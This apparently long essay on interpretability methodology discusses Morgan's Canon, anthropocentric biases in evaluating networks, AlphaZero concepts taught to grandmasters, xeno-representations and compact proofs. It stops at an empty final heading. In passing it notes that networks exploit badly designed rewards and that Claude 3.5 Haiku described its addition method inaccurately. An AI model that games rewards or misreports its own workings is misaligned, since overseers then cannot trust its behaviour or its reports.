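People preferred explanations in human terms before neural networks existed. When a dog opens a gate, we most easily explain it as we would for a person, by saying that the dog wanted to get out and understood the latch. Comparative psychologists, who study the mental capacities of different species, have argued about such explanations since the 1890s, and philosophers have more recently extended the argument to AI.

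### Morgan's Canon

In 1894 the British scholar Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed that we should never attribute an action to a "higher" mental faculty if a "lower" one can explain it, a rule psychologists now call Morgan's Canon. Morgan's dog could open a gate, but it had first lifted the latch with its head by accident and eventually learned to repeat the movement. Trial and error can explain this, so under the Canon we should not conclude that the dog understood latches.

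On one common reading, the Canon is a safeguard against anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits to non-humans without enough evidence. Most researchers now read it as a preference for simple explanations. But according to OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, "simple" has several meanings that can conflict. Suppose chimpanzees solve a puzzle either by associative learning (learning which events go together) alone, or by associative learning plus human-like causal reasoning. The first explanation needs fewer mental processes, but the second may need fewer evolutionary changes, because chimpanzees and humans are closely related and could have inherited causal reasoning from a shared ancestor.

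Morgan warned that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". He noticed that explanations often seem simple because they appeal to familiar human traits. For example, "The dog understood the latch" is short mainly because English already has the word "understood". The same confusion between simplicity and legibility affects explanations of neural networks.

Many philosophers want to restrict the Canon or drop it. Curry, in *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief*, argues that researchers have often misread it as condemning any mental explanation of behaviour when a behaviourist one is available. A more modest version of the Canon seems easier to defend. Associative learning occurs in nearly all vertebrates and several invertebrates. If researchers know that a species is capable of it, it makes sense to rule out that explanation before inferring anything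 more sophisticated. The "lower" explanation then gets priority because of evidence about the species, not because of its place on a scale of faculties.

### The opposite error

Caution about anthropomorphism can become a bias of its own. Someone who assumes that only animals that navigate by sight can have mental maps will overlook bats and dolphins, which might build such maps by echolocation. In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, the philosopher Buckner named a worse form of this bias "anthropofabulation", which means measuring other minds against an exaggerated picture of human ones, usually one drawn from introspection or cultural tradition. For example, researchers have compared humans sitting on a familiar caregiver's lap with chimpanzees facing strangers behind Plexiglas, as if human performance couldn't depend on such comforts. Morgan's Canon doesn't prevent this, because it only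 limits what researchers attribute to the animal.

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors*, found the same bias in four common criticisms of deep neural networks:

| Criticism of networks | Buckner's reply about people |
|---|---|
| They need far more examples than people do | Ten minutes with a new toy may give an infant tens of thousands of training examples |
| They confidently label images that look meaningless | People who have to choose from a list of labels can often predict the network's choice |
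| Nobody can see how they reach decisions | People often misreport the causes of their own choices |
| They exploit badly designed rewards | Players of one video game spent twelve hours building and dismantling statues for a small bonus |

The first reply depends on how we count examples. Human vision takes in roughly ten to twelve images per second, or 6,000 to 7,200 in ten minutes, and the brain may replay them many times during sleep. Nobody knows which of these images should count as separate examples, but counting the whole session as one example is surely an undercount.

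The reply about opacity is more relevant to interpretability. Buckner separates the causes of a decision from its justification, and argues that people confuse the two because they believe introspection reveals both. In experiments on "choice blindness", researchers ask people to choose between options, distract them, then hand them an option they didn't choose. Most people readily explain why they chose it, often without noticing the swap.

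He also discusses a program that generated reasons for a robot's moves in the game *Frogger*, based on what human players had said in similar situations. People preferred these reasons to a plain statement of each move. They liked a list of the robot's confidence values least, although it was perhaps the most accurate account of what caused the moves. This fits the worry that people prefer plausible explanations to faithful ones. But the study compared only three kinds of commentary, and people may have disliked the confidence values because bare numbers don't explain much.

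Strange-looking units are also weaker evidence of alien processing than they seem. Images generated to activate units in an image network as strongly as possible included hybrids such as "pig-snails". The same procedure produced similarly odd images for a neuron in a live monkey.

None of this makes networks easier to understand, and Buckner accepts that there may be good reason to demand more of them than of people. But comparing them with people can change how we interpret results. Anyone who dismisses a language model's arithmetic as "only" a bag of heuristics implicitly assumes that people run a clean algorithm. Buckner cites research in which students' mathematical demonstrations relied more on perception and pattern matching than we'd expect. Schools teach people to carry the one when they write sums down, but that may be a poor description of how an adult adds 36 and 59.

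### When failure or strangeness misleads

*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two further biases. The first, called auxiliary oversight, is assuming that a model lacks an ability because it failed a test, when something else may have caused the failure.

A test sometimes requires a skill besides the one it is meant to measure. To find out whether a model is sensitive to grammar, researchers can ask it whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence, or they can compare the probabilities it assigns to the two. Comparing probabilities often gives better results, because answering the question also requires the model to make an explicit judgement about grammar.

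A model may also need more computation than the test allows. One experimental model can repeat an internal step as many times as researchers choose. In one test sentence, someone putting glow sticks in jars had to get larger jars because something was "too big". After a few repetitions, the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big, but after more it favoured "glow sticks", the right answer. Finally, one mechanism can interfere with another. A network learning modular addition can already have a general method but give worse results because memorised answers still affect its output.

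Tests of explanations can fail for similar reasons. For example, a search may miss the place where a network stores a variable, or a steering prompt may contain nothing for a copying feature to copy.

The second bias, mechanistic chauvinism, is the assumption that a strategy can't be general if it differs substantially from the human one, even when the model performs as well as people or better. Millière and Rathkopf reply that competence depends on whether the strategy works on new cases. A table of memorised sums doesn't, but a general method for addition does, however much it differs from ours. Networks that add with waves on a circle show that such methods exist.

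This standard doesn't apply directly to interpretability. A table of memorised sums may not count as competence, but it is still a mechanism, and finding one would explain why the network fails on new sums.

### Human concepts as search templates

One could object that we should judge language models by human standards, since they learn from human data and humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language.

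Millière and Rathkopf agree that research presumably has to start from human abilities. But they treat these abilities as a search template, which describes what to look for first, and not as a list of conditions that a model must meet. They also insist that whether a model has an ability should be an empirical question. If "reasoning" were defined as a process carried out by neurons, no experiment could show that a computer reasons.

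They borrow this idea from Boyle's (2023) account of "investigative kinds" in *Disagreement & classification in comparative cognitive science*. An investigative kind is a group of things that researchers presume belong together because of some shared mechanism or structure, before they know what it is. In her example, polar bears, scientists started with big white bears in the Arctic and looked for what united them. Geneticists settled on ancestry and interbreeding, and ecologists on the bears' place in their ecosystem. The two fields now classify the brown-coated ABC Island bears differently, because these bears can interbreed with polar bears but live like brown bears. The original category was still a good place to start, although neither field kept it unchanged.

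Looking for a human ability in animals can also change how we understand it in people. Psychologists who looked for "insight" in animals, meaning a sudden solution after being stuck, often found that ordinary associative learning could explain the behaviour. This added to doubts about whether human insight is a single process.

On this approach, researchers can reasonably start with the guess that "the network adds a and b, then adds c", and revise it if it fits poorly. Li and colleagues did this when they used a candidate algorithm's failures to work out which variable it lacked. Millière and Rathkopf expect that many rounds of revision could lead to categories that suit language models better than they suit people.

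Boyle cautions that looking at mechanisms doesn't end disputes about classification. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, searches through possible future moves but has no hippocampus, a brain area central to mental simulation in humans. Whether its search counts as mental simulation depends on how broadly we define the term, which depends on what we want to explain. Researchers can agree on every step of a network's computation and still disagree about whether to call it "planning".

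### Seeing a human method where there is none

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined simple vehicles with two light sensors and a motor for each wheel. If each sensor is wired to the motor on its own side, the wheel nearer a lamp turns faster and the vehicle swerves away. If the wires cross, the vehicle turns towards the lamp and speeds up. Observers tend to see fear in the first vehicle and aggression in the second. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) use these vehicles in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* to illustrate how a human point of reference can distort interpretation. Anyone can look at a vehicle's wiring and see that nothing in it corresponds to fear, but researchers have no diagram that would let them check a large network this way until they have explained it.

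Funke and colleagues also ran into the problem in their own experiment. They trained an image network, ResNet-50, to tell whether a picture contained a closed outline among distracting line fragments. It was right 99.95% of the time, compared with about 88% for people. But its accuracy fell almost to chance when the researchers changed the colour or thickness of the lines. This suggests that it did not integrate the line across the whole image, as humans probably do, although its high score could easily be read that way.

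They then trained a second network that could use only 33-by-33-pixel patches of the image. It still reached nearly 90% accuracy, mostly by detecting the loose ends of short lines, which the distractors in the training images didn't have. So the task doesn't require following the whole outline.

The first network doesn't seem to have relied heavily on loose ends, even though the second did. When Funke and colleagues added distractors with short lines, the second network failed and the first still did well. They had shown that one readable explanation wasn't necessary and found another that worked, but this second explanation was still a poor account of the first network.

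The opposite error is to treat an unfamiliar mechanism as no mechanism. A researcher might test a few textbook algorithms, get low scores for all of them, and report that the network has no systematic method. Another might discard a feature as noise because nobody can describe when it is active. Both conclusions go beyond the evidence, since the tests covered only methods and descriptions that people had thought of.

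Researchers trying to avoid this error should still require an unfamiliar mechanism to pass the same tests as a familiar one, including interventions and predictions about new inputs. Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can decode a feature or circuit that contributes little to what the network does.

### How researchers write about models

Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, looked for human-centred assumptions in the language of research papers. They used a score that hides the name of a system in a sentence and asks a small language model which pronoun would fit the gap:

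A = log [ (P(he) + P(she)) / P(it) ]

where P is the probability of each pronoun. If "he" and "she" together get 0.05 and "it" gets 0.04, A is positive and the sentence counts as anthropomorphic. An abstract counts if it has at least one such sentence.

Among computer science abstracts that mention a system, network or model, the share rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. For papers about large language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%. In a separate collection of language processing papers, interpretability was among the topics with the highest rates, along with ethics and dialogue systems.

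These numbers show that human-like wording is common, but they are weak evidence about how researchers choose explanations. The verbs most typical of high-scoring sentences include "understand" and "mislead", but also "train" and "prompt", which are ordinary technical terms in this field. The scores may partly reflect the papers' subject.

The score could also miss the bias that matters most for interpretability. "The layer multiplies two matrices" doesn't describe the layer as a person, but it may attribute a textbook operation to a network that does something else. Conversely, a researcher can write that a model "knows" a fact and then test carefully where the fact is stored. Ibrahim and Cheng list steering with mechanistic interpretability among the promising non-anthropomorphic approaches.

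### Which lessons carry over to networks

The most important difference between animals and networks for applying this advice is that researchers can change any internal state of a network and rerun the same input, which they can't do with a dog. Morgan's Canon is a default for cases where behaviour fits two explanations. With a network, it is often better to look for an intervention for which the explanations predict different results. This reduces the need for a default but doesn't remove it, since several incompatible explanations can fit the same intervention results, and researchers can't test an explanation that nobody has proposed.

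Networks also share no ancestry with us, so the evolutionary argument that can favour human-like reasoning in chimpanzees does not support a human-like algorithm in a network. There is no established scale of "higher" and "lower" processes for networks either, so the Canon in its original form is of little use.

The modest version of the Canon is easier to defend. Researchers already know some tendencies of a given kind of network, such as memorising answers or using small local cues, and can rule these out before claiming anything more sophisticated. Two examples of such tests are Funke and colleagues' patch network and the randomised network that Heap and colleagues used as a baseline for interpretability scores.

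Unlike animals, language models learn from human text. Ibrahim and Cheng grant that this may make some human framing inevitable and even desirable. Representing many of the distinctions people draw should help a model predict what they write, so human concepts are a better first guess for a language model than for a network trained on protein structures.

But text mostly records people's conclusions and explanations, and much less about how their brains reached those conclusions. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it added numbers by the textbook method, but it used a different one. The human origin of the training data is therefore better evidence about which concepts a language model represents than about the algorithms it runs on them. Even the evidence about concepts may weaken when developers train models further by rewarding correct answers, because the reward doesn't depend on whether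 a person would recognise how the model reached the answer.

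## Do networks use concepts that people lack?

AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol surprised both Lee and the commentators. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) suggest that AlphaGo may have based the move on a general concept that human players hadn't thought of and still don't understand.

"A concept that people lack" can mean one that people haven't formed yet but could learn, one that researchers can locate in a network and change but can't put into words, or one that nobody could ever grasp. The evidence is best for concepts that people could learn, and it doesn't establish either of the stronger claims.

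People's concepts also change. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. By this definition, "smartphone" wasn't a human concept a hundred years ago. A network's concept can likewise become a human one once somebody learns it.

### Alien concepts and explanatory optimism

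In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve the word "alien" for concepts that affect the network's computation but can't effectively be translated into human terms, so nobody could grasp them. This is much stricter than calling a decomposition alien when its parts match no human concept. People might still be able to learn all of those parts.

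Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that networks have few or no alien concepts that are vital to their behaviour. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong version holds that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence within some "explanatory complexity class". The weak version holds that they can understand most of it. In both versions, people may use notes, tools and as much time as they need.

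They don't argue that the principle is true, but invite others to formalise it and then prove or refute it. They do offer an analogy: any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, so perhaps any sufficiently general intelligence can understand any other in its class. But a person with enough paper could simulate a network by carrying out every multiplication, and get the right output, without understanding how the network works. The "class" also hasn't been defined yet, and if it meant "intelligences that people can understand", the principle would be true by definition.

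Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if at least the weak version holds. This follows if success requires people to understand the network's concepts, but not if predicting its behaviour is enough, as Sharkey and colleagues' definition allows.

### Image features that people don't use

Some of the older evidence for non-human concepts comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. In a well-known case, adding noise too faint for people to notice made an image network classify a panda as a gibbon. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed that such networks had learned real regularities rather than faulty concepts, and that these regularities reliably predict the right class in new, natural images even though people don't use them.

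Freiesleben's example of a non-human feature is a texture typical of sweaters. The texture is good evidence that a picture shows a sweater, but people probably ignore it because other features are more predictive and easier to see from a distance. It is non-human only in the sense that people don't rely on it, since it doesn't seem hard to understand. Whether people could understand all such features is an open question.

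Freiesleben also doubts that networks weight these features sensibly. For example, the shape of the animal in a panda picture should outweigh the texture, even if the texture is gibbon-like. He speculates that the useful concepts people don't use far outnumber the ones they do, but nobody has counted either kind.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for concepts that chess players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

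To choose a move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with others it had considered and rejected, and looked for a direction v in its activations that separated them:

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations in the preferred and the rejected continuation. (For concepts that AlphaZero avoids, the inequality is reversed.) Among the directions that satisfied this, they chose the one with the smallest ‖v‖₁, the same measure of sparsity that SAEs use. Some further condition, such as a minimum difference, has to exclude the direction with all zeros. The search needs no human labels. To favour ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training, the researchers used only positions where two versions of it, 75 points apart on the Elo scale of playing strength, disagreed about the best move.

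They then filtered the candidates for teachability. For the student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as its teacher less than 20% of the time in positions involving the concept. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on others, and trained a control student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

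The other filter was for novelty. The researchers recorded AlphaZero's activations on 17,184 positions from its own games and the same number from top-level human games. They kept a concept only if the main directions in the activations from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than those from the human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the teachability filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

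Schut and colleagues judge whether a concept is novel by comparing AlphaZero's games with human games, so a grandmaster could already know a "novel" idea that seldom appears in human games. In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's own games covered 8,269 independent directions and those from human games covered 7,857, although the board positions in AlphaZero's games were no more varied. The researchers take this as a hint that AlphaZero's games contain extra concepts. But both sets of activations come from AlphaZero's network, which trained on its own games and may simply respond to them in more varied ways.

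In one of their examples, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook, but AlphaZero moves White's queen back and regroups on the other side of the board. This is slow and relieves the pressure on the king, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. In the later journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) describe the concept behind this plan as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and say that such concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them.

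The four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried to find the best moves in positions that involved the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in example positions and were tested again. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often after the teaching, which is encouraging evidence that people can learn something a network discovered without them. However, the study compared the four players only with their own earlier results, so it is hard to know whether they learned a particular concept or just got used to AlphaZero's style. For the student networks, training on random positions controlled for this.

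According to Schut and colleagues, the concepts often combine familiar chess ideas in ways that break with traditional principles, so at least some of the novelty comes from the combination. The study also can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts are beyond human understanding, because the teachability filter discards them. A concept could fail that test because it applied to only one position, was noise, or was too hard to learn from examples.

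The grandmasters learned from examples, without a definition, so people can acquire a concept, at least in part, before anyone can put it into words.

### Do new words make machine concepts legible?

Hewitt and colleagues propose that researchers coin new words for machine concepts. If a neuron seems to track sentiment, for example, they would call its concept "sentiment_M", with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment. This should help prevent the errors that familiar names cause. A short word is also easier to reuse and combine with other words than a paragraph of description.

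The researchers tested the idea by adding new words to the vocabulary of Gemma, a language model. Training changed only the list of numbers that represents each new word. For one word, "good_M", Gemma wrote several answers to each instruction and scored them, and the researchers trained the word on pairs of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. Gemma then scored its own answers an average of 3.8 out of 5 when asked for an "extremely good_M" response, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good_M". The answers it had scored lowest were often refusals, and when asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good_M, it refused to provide "unsafe or inappropriate" recipes.

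So the word gives people some control over the model, but it is less clear that the word makes a machine concept legible. Without the same test on the ordinary word "good", we can't tell how much the new word adds. The concept also had an English description from the start: "answers that Gemma scores highly". The researchers learned that Gemma gives effusive answers high scores and refusals low scores by reading the answers and describing them in ordinary words.

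Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. They also grant that existing words may be enough to describe any concept, even if the description is long and cumbersome. Their proposal to coin new words therefore mainly helps with concepts that people could learn anyway. If nobody understands a direction, a new word for it only gives it a label.

A better test would need human learners. One group could learn a new word from examples, while another got the best available description in English. Both would predict which new cases the word covers and what happens when it is combined with other words, as in "short but good_M". If the group that learned from examples did better, it would have learned something the description left out.

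### More distinctions than descriptions

In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) ask whether language models use distinctions that no human concept adequately captures. They call these xeno-representations. As part of their argument, they count the distinctions that a network's internal states make possible.

Suppose a layer has ten neurons, each either on or off, so it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. A property divides these states into those that have it and those that don't, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible properties, or about 10³⁰⁸. With 26 letters and a space, there are only about 10¹⁴³ strings of up to 100 characters, and most of those are gibberish. Almost none of the properties can therefore be described in 100 characters or fewer.

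If we treat the number of states as infinite, as mathematicians often do, some properties of those states have no finite description. All finite descriptions can be put in a numbered list, but Cantor's theorem implies that infinitely many states have too many properties to list this way.

The argument is valid, but it concerns properties that a network *could* have. It applies equally to a network with random weights or to a row of ten light switches. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that most of these properties are arbitrary and that only experiments can show which ones a trained model uses.

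Suppose the next layer has 20 neurons, each of which switches on when a weighted sum of the first ten exceeds a cut-off. Those neurons respond to 20 of the 10³⁰⁸ properties, and ten weights and a cut-off describe each one completely. Any real network also has a finite description, because its code and stored weights specify everything it computes. So no real network can use a property that has no finite description.

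Legibility depends on whether the properties a network uses have short descriptions in terms that people understand. Eleven numbers are a short description, but they may mean nothing to a reader, so counting them doesn't show whether the description is legible.

Pierucci and colleagues make a better argument, based on how researchers search for concepts. Most methods either start from human labels or are judged by them, so researchers would mostly find familiar concepts even if networks were full of unfamiliar ones. This is a good reason not to treat the lack of known examples as evidence against xeno-representations, but it isn't evidence that they exist.

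### How could researchers find one?

Pierucci and colleagues haven't run any experiments, but they outline how a search could work. Researchers would identify a representation first and interpret it afterwards:

1. Look for a direction, region or pattern that recurs across many contexts, without deciding what it should mean.
2. Choose an effect to measure, then steer or remove the candidate on new data. The effect needn't be a familiar one. It could be whether the first and fifteenth words of the output both contain the letter "a".
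3. Make matching changes in random directions, and check that the candidate's effect isn't just general disruption.
4. Map how the candidate relates to other representations, for example which ones it is closest to.
5. Try to describe it in human terms.

For the third step, they suggest a Bayes factor, P(D | specific effect) / P(D | no specific effect), where D is the data from the interventions and controls. A value of 10 would mean the data are ten times as probable if the candidate has an effect of its own as if it doesn't.

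A candidate would count as a xeno-representation if it was stable and affected the output, but every attempt to describe it gave a weak or inconsistent answer. However, descriptions can also fail for ordinary reasons. The candidate may mix two nameable features, like "cat + car". The tool that writes the descriptions may be poor. Or researchers may be using the wrong notation, as they were with modular multiplication before *The Discrete-Log Clock* relabelled the numbers. It would help to train networks on obscure concepts that people do understand and see how often the same tools fail to describe them. If the tools fail half the time, their failure to describe a new candidate is only weak evidence that people lack the concept.

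Pierucci and colleagues also imagine moving a model's activations gradually from "love" towards "Gödel's second incompleteness theorem". If the model's text changed smoothly and in the same way each time, they think this could reveal a relation that people have no concept for. But a language model's word probabilities generally change smoothly as its activations do, so we would expect gradual, repeatable changes between almost any two points. An effect at the halfway point that we couldn't predict from the two ends would be more interesting.

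Even a successful search would only find a concept that researchers can locate but can't yet describe. It couldn't show that people will never understand the concept.

### Reasons to expect shared concepts

Different networks seem to learn similar things, which is one reason to doubt that they have many concepts that people lack. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, increasingly capable models tend towards a shared representation of reality, even when they are trained on different kinds of data. If the structure of the world drives this, people's concepts may well reflect the same structure. But Gröger and colleagues, cited by Pierucci and colleagues, later corrected the similarity measures for model size and found much weaker evidence of overall convergence, although the models still matched on which items are close neighbours. Similarity between networks also doesn't show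 that people share their concepts.

AlphaZero is a useful case because it never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from its activations. A method that didn't start from a list of concepts also found several factors that people could interpret. This is fairly strong evidence that learning a task well can lead a network to some human concepts. But Schut and colleagues also found their new concepts in AlphaZero, so a network can share many of our concepts and still have others that we lack.

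Some claims that networks contain human concepts are also weaker than they sound. Freiesleben examines network dissection, a method that compares the part of an image where a unit is active with the part that people have labelled with a concept. The score is the area where the two overlap, divided by the total area they cover. A unit counts as a match at a score of 0.04, and even the best examples shown reach only about 0.30. In the network with the most matches, a small fraction of units passed, and only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts but don't store them in single units.

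Language models are trained on data that people produced, which is another reason to expect them to share human concepts. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap between human and model concepts may have narrowed while models were approaching human performance, but will probably widen as models surpass it. This is plausible, but better performance doesn't by itself require new concepts. Schut and colleagues point out that a system can also surpass people through computing power alone. Early chess engines did this with knowledge that people had written into them.

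### What if there is no compact mechanism to find?

A network can also be hard to explain without having any unfamiliar concepts. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that anyone can describe a large network both exactly and concisely, because the world it models is too complex. They compare the problem to understanding the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have mapped all the connections in its nervous system, but the map isn't enough. The comparison is loose, since a network is much easier to experiment on than an animal, but complete access to networks hasn't produced understanding either. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that researchers should aim for useful abstractions instead of exact descriptions.

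Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise accept that one can only interpret a network at some chosen level of precision. A very precise explanation would have to include a lot of noise. The principle that people can understand everything *important* therefore depends on how much detail counts as important.

The bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found, for example, is hard to understand because there is too much to keep track of. As far as anyone knows, people don't lack a concept that would make it clear.

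Researchers could try to test whether a network is hard to explain because its mechanism is unfamiliar or because the explanation is too long. They could rank the network's variables by their effect on the output, whether or not anyone can label them, and measure how much of the network's behaviour the top 10, 100 and 1,000 reproduce. If 30 variables without labels reproduced nearly all of it, the network would have a compact mechanism that people don't yet have words for. If it took thousands of variables, most of them easy to label, the main obstacle would be the length of the explanation. The result would hold only for the way the researchers chose to divide the network into variables, because another way might need far fewer.

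## Which tie-breakers track the network and which serve the reader?

When several explanations have passed the same tests, researchers have to choose on some other ground. They may prefer the one with named variables, the shortest formula, or the one that turns up again in other networks. Some of these tie-breakers could help to find out what the network computes, while others mainly make the explanation easier to use. Three questions help to separate them:

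1. Would the choice change if someone else read the explanations? A physicist may find a Fourier transform easy to read where a doctor doesn't.
2. Do the favoured explanations better predict inputs and interventions that played no part in choosing them?
3. Does the tie-breaker stop researchers from finding a learned algorithm in a random or untrained network?

A tie-breaker that depends on the reader could still be a good guide if the explanations people find readable are also the ones that match the network. This needs evidence, and the most direct test is whether those explanations predict unseen cases. An explanation can accurately describe what a random network computes, but it is wrong if it attributes a learned method to that network.

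### The best case for named variables

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted when a language model would be wrong by using variables that people had proposed. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct five tasks, including the name task and checking whether a price lies in a range. They altered the prompts in ten ways that left the right method unchanged, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign or using names from another language. The model made more mistakes on the altered prompts. For example, rewording the name task lowered the model's accuracy from 98% to 71%.

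Their main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model still computes the variable. In the name task, the variable is whether the right name comes first or second. The researchers copy the state that holds this variable from a new prompt into several old prompts that the model answered correctly. If the model's answer to the new prompt is the second name, it should then give the second name in each old prompt. The more often it does, the higher the estimated probability that the new answer is right.

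Huang and colleagues scored each method by how often it rated a right answer above a wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. With the lira sign, counterfactual simulation scored 0.856, the model's own confidence 0.631, and a probe on the last token of the prompt 0.627. With foreign names, the same three methods scored 0.997, 0.767 and 0.607. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten altered settings. However, its score with the lira sign depended on researchers specifying how to read the answer out of the model's text. A version that compared only the first few tokens scored 0.624.

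These comparisons change both the method and the part of the network it uses. A cleaner comparison applies the same kind of probe to different activations. Averaged over the ten settings, the probe scored 0.78 on the causal variables, 0.71 on the last token, and 0.68 on activations outside those variables. But on reworded name prompts, the activations outside the variables did better (0.749 against 0.665).

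The study by Huang and colleagues is the best evidence so far that variables proposed by people can predict behaviour in new conditions. But it compared causal variables with non-causal features, and people proposed every causal variable. It therefore supports preferring causal variables, and does not show whether *named* causal variables predict better than unnamed ones. Testing that would require repeating the same ten settings with variables found by a search without human candidates.

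As another tie-breaker between two states with similar IIA, Huang and colleagues suggest preferring the one that better predicts whether the model's answers will be right. Some states in early layers had a high IIA but hardly predicted correctness, probably because the model computes them correctly even when it goes on to make a mistake.

### Nine tie-breakers compared

In the table, "argued" marks a verdict that rests on an argument and not on data.

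| Tie-breaker | Does the choice depend on the reader? | Do favoured explanations predict unseen cases better? | Does it guard against random networks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named variables | Yes (argued) | Better than non-causal features, as Huang and colleagues found; no test against unnamed causal variables | Not alone: flexible maps fitted a named variable to random networks |
| Symbolic form | Partly, because length depends on the symbols allowed (argued) | Mixed: the Clock formula predicted outputs well but left the hidden layer unexplained | Probably, if the formula has to predict every output (argued) |
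| One meaning per feature | Yes: automated scores and human ratings agree only in part | Weakly: a rank correlation of 0.30 with steering, across whole SAEs | No: random versions of larger models scored about as well as trained ones |
| Linear alignment maps | No (argued) | Unclear: they can miss variables stored non-linearly (argued) | Largely: in one model, IIA rose as training progressed |
| Success on held-out interventions | No, once someone has fixed the tests (argued) | Yes for similar cases, less surely for different ones (argued) | Only with restricted maps or very different test cases |
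| Sparsity | No (argued) | Not reliably: a tiny circuit for the name task hid other routes | Doubtful: researchers can fit SAEs to random networks too |
| Readability from weights | Yes (argued) | Promising in small networks, where it explained how neurons double an angle | No test |
| Stability when data or method change | No (argued) | No direct test; a stable explanation can still be wrong (argued) | Not alone: a method can repeat the same error (argued) |
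| Recurrence across networks | No (argued) | No direct test | Partly: random networks also share an architecture (argued) |

None of the nine tie-breakers has data showing that it meets all three criteria. Held-out interventions combined with a linear map come closest, because the map limits how much the researcher's own search can contribute, and the held-out cases expose some of what it still contributes. Named variables and single-meaning features mainly serve the reader. Symbolic form partly tracks the network and partly serves the reader, because a short formula makes many predictions from few assumptions, but what counts as short depends on the choice of symbols.

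The many "argued" entries show a gap in the evidence. Researchers use all nine tie-breakers, but for most of them nobody has tested whether the explanation the tie-breaker picks does better on something new than the others with equal scores.

### Compact proofs

Two newer criteria don't need a human reader to judge the explanation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn an explanation into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. They then measure how high the minimum is and how much computation it takes. A good explanation should give a high minimum with little computation. Both criteria are needed because running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy without requiring any understanding, while a minimum of 0% takes no computation but is uninformative.

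The trivial interpretation, in which the network is its own explanation, does badly on this criterion because it offers no shortcut, not because it is hard to read.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs. They put about 3.4 times as much attention on a number as on the number one below it, then copy whatever they attend to. Given 40, 38, 12 and 5, a typical network puts about 92% of its attention on 40.

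The researchers used this to avoid checking every input. For one family of proofs, they showed that it is enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. To cover 5, 12, 40, 38, the proof checks sequences made from 40, 38 and 5, and from 40, 38 and 12. If the network gets all of those right, it must get the original right too. Shorter proofs also use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size.

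| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the link between size and attention | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 2 million | 34.9% |

More faithful explanations tended to give better guarantees. Some of the short proofs treat attention as depending on a single direction in the network, and their guarantees were higher for networks where this was closer to true. The relationship was moderate even in the clearest case, with an R² of 0.41. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to grade the accuracy and simplicity of explanations obtained by any other method.

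A compact proof also can't show that a random network has an ability it lacks, because the accuracy the proof guarantees never exceeds the true accuracy. People found the explanation in this experiment by ordinary methods, but a decomposition whose parts had no names would give the same guarantee if it allowed the same shortcuts in the proof.

The drawback is that wherever the explanation leaves something out, a proof has to assume the value that would do the most damage. The network's attention depends on several matrices multiplied together, and when Gross and colleagues simplified each one separately, the worst-case errors multiplied until the guarantee was useless, although the actual error was small. They suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why small errors don't build up in a real network. A low guarantee can also come from a clumsy proof, as the last two rows of the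 table show. So a good explanation can score badly on this criterion, and we should expect that to happen more often in networks with more layers.

### Heuristic explanations

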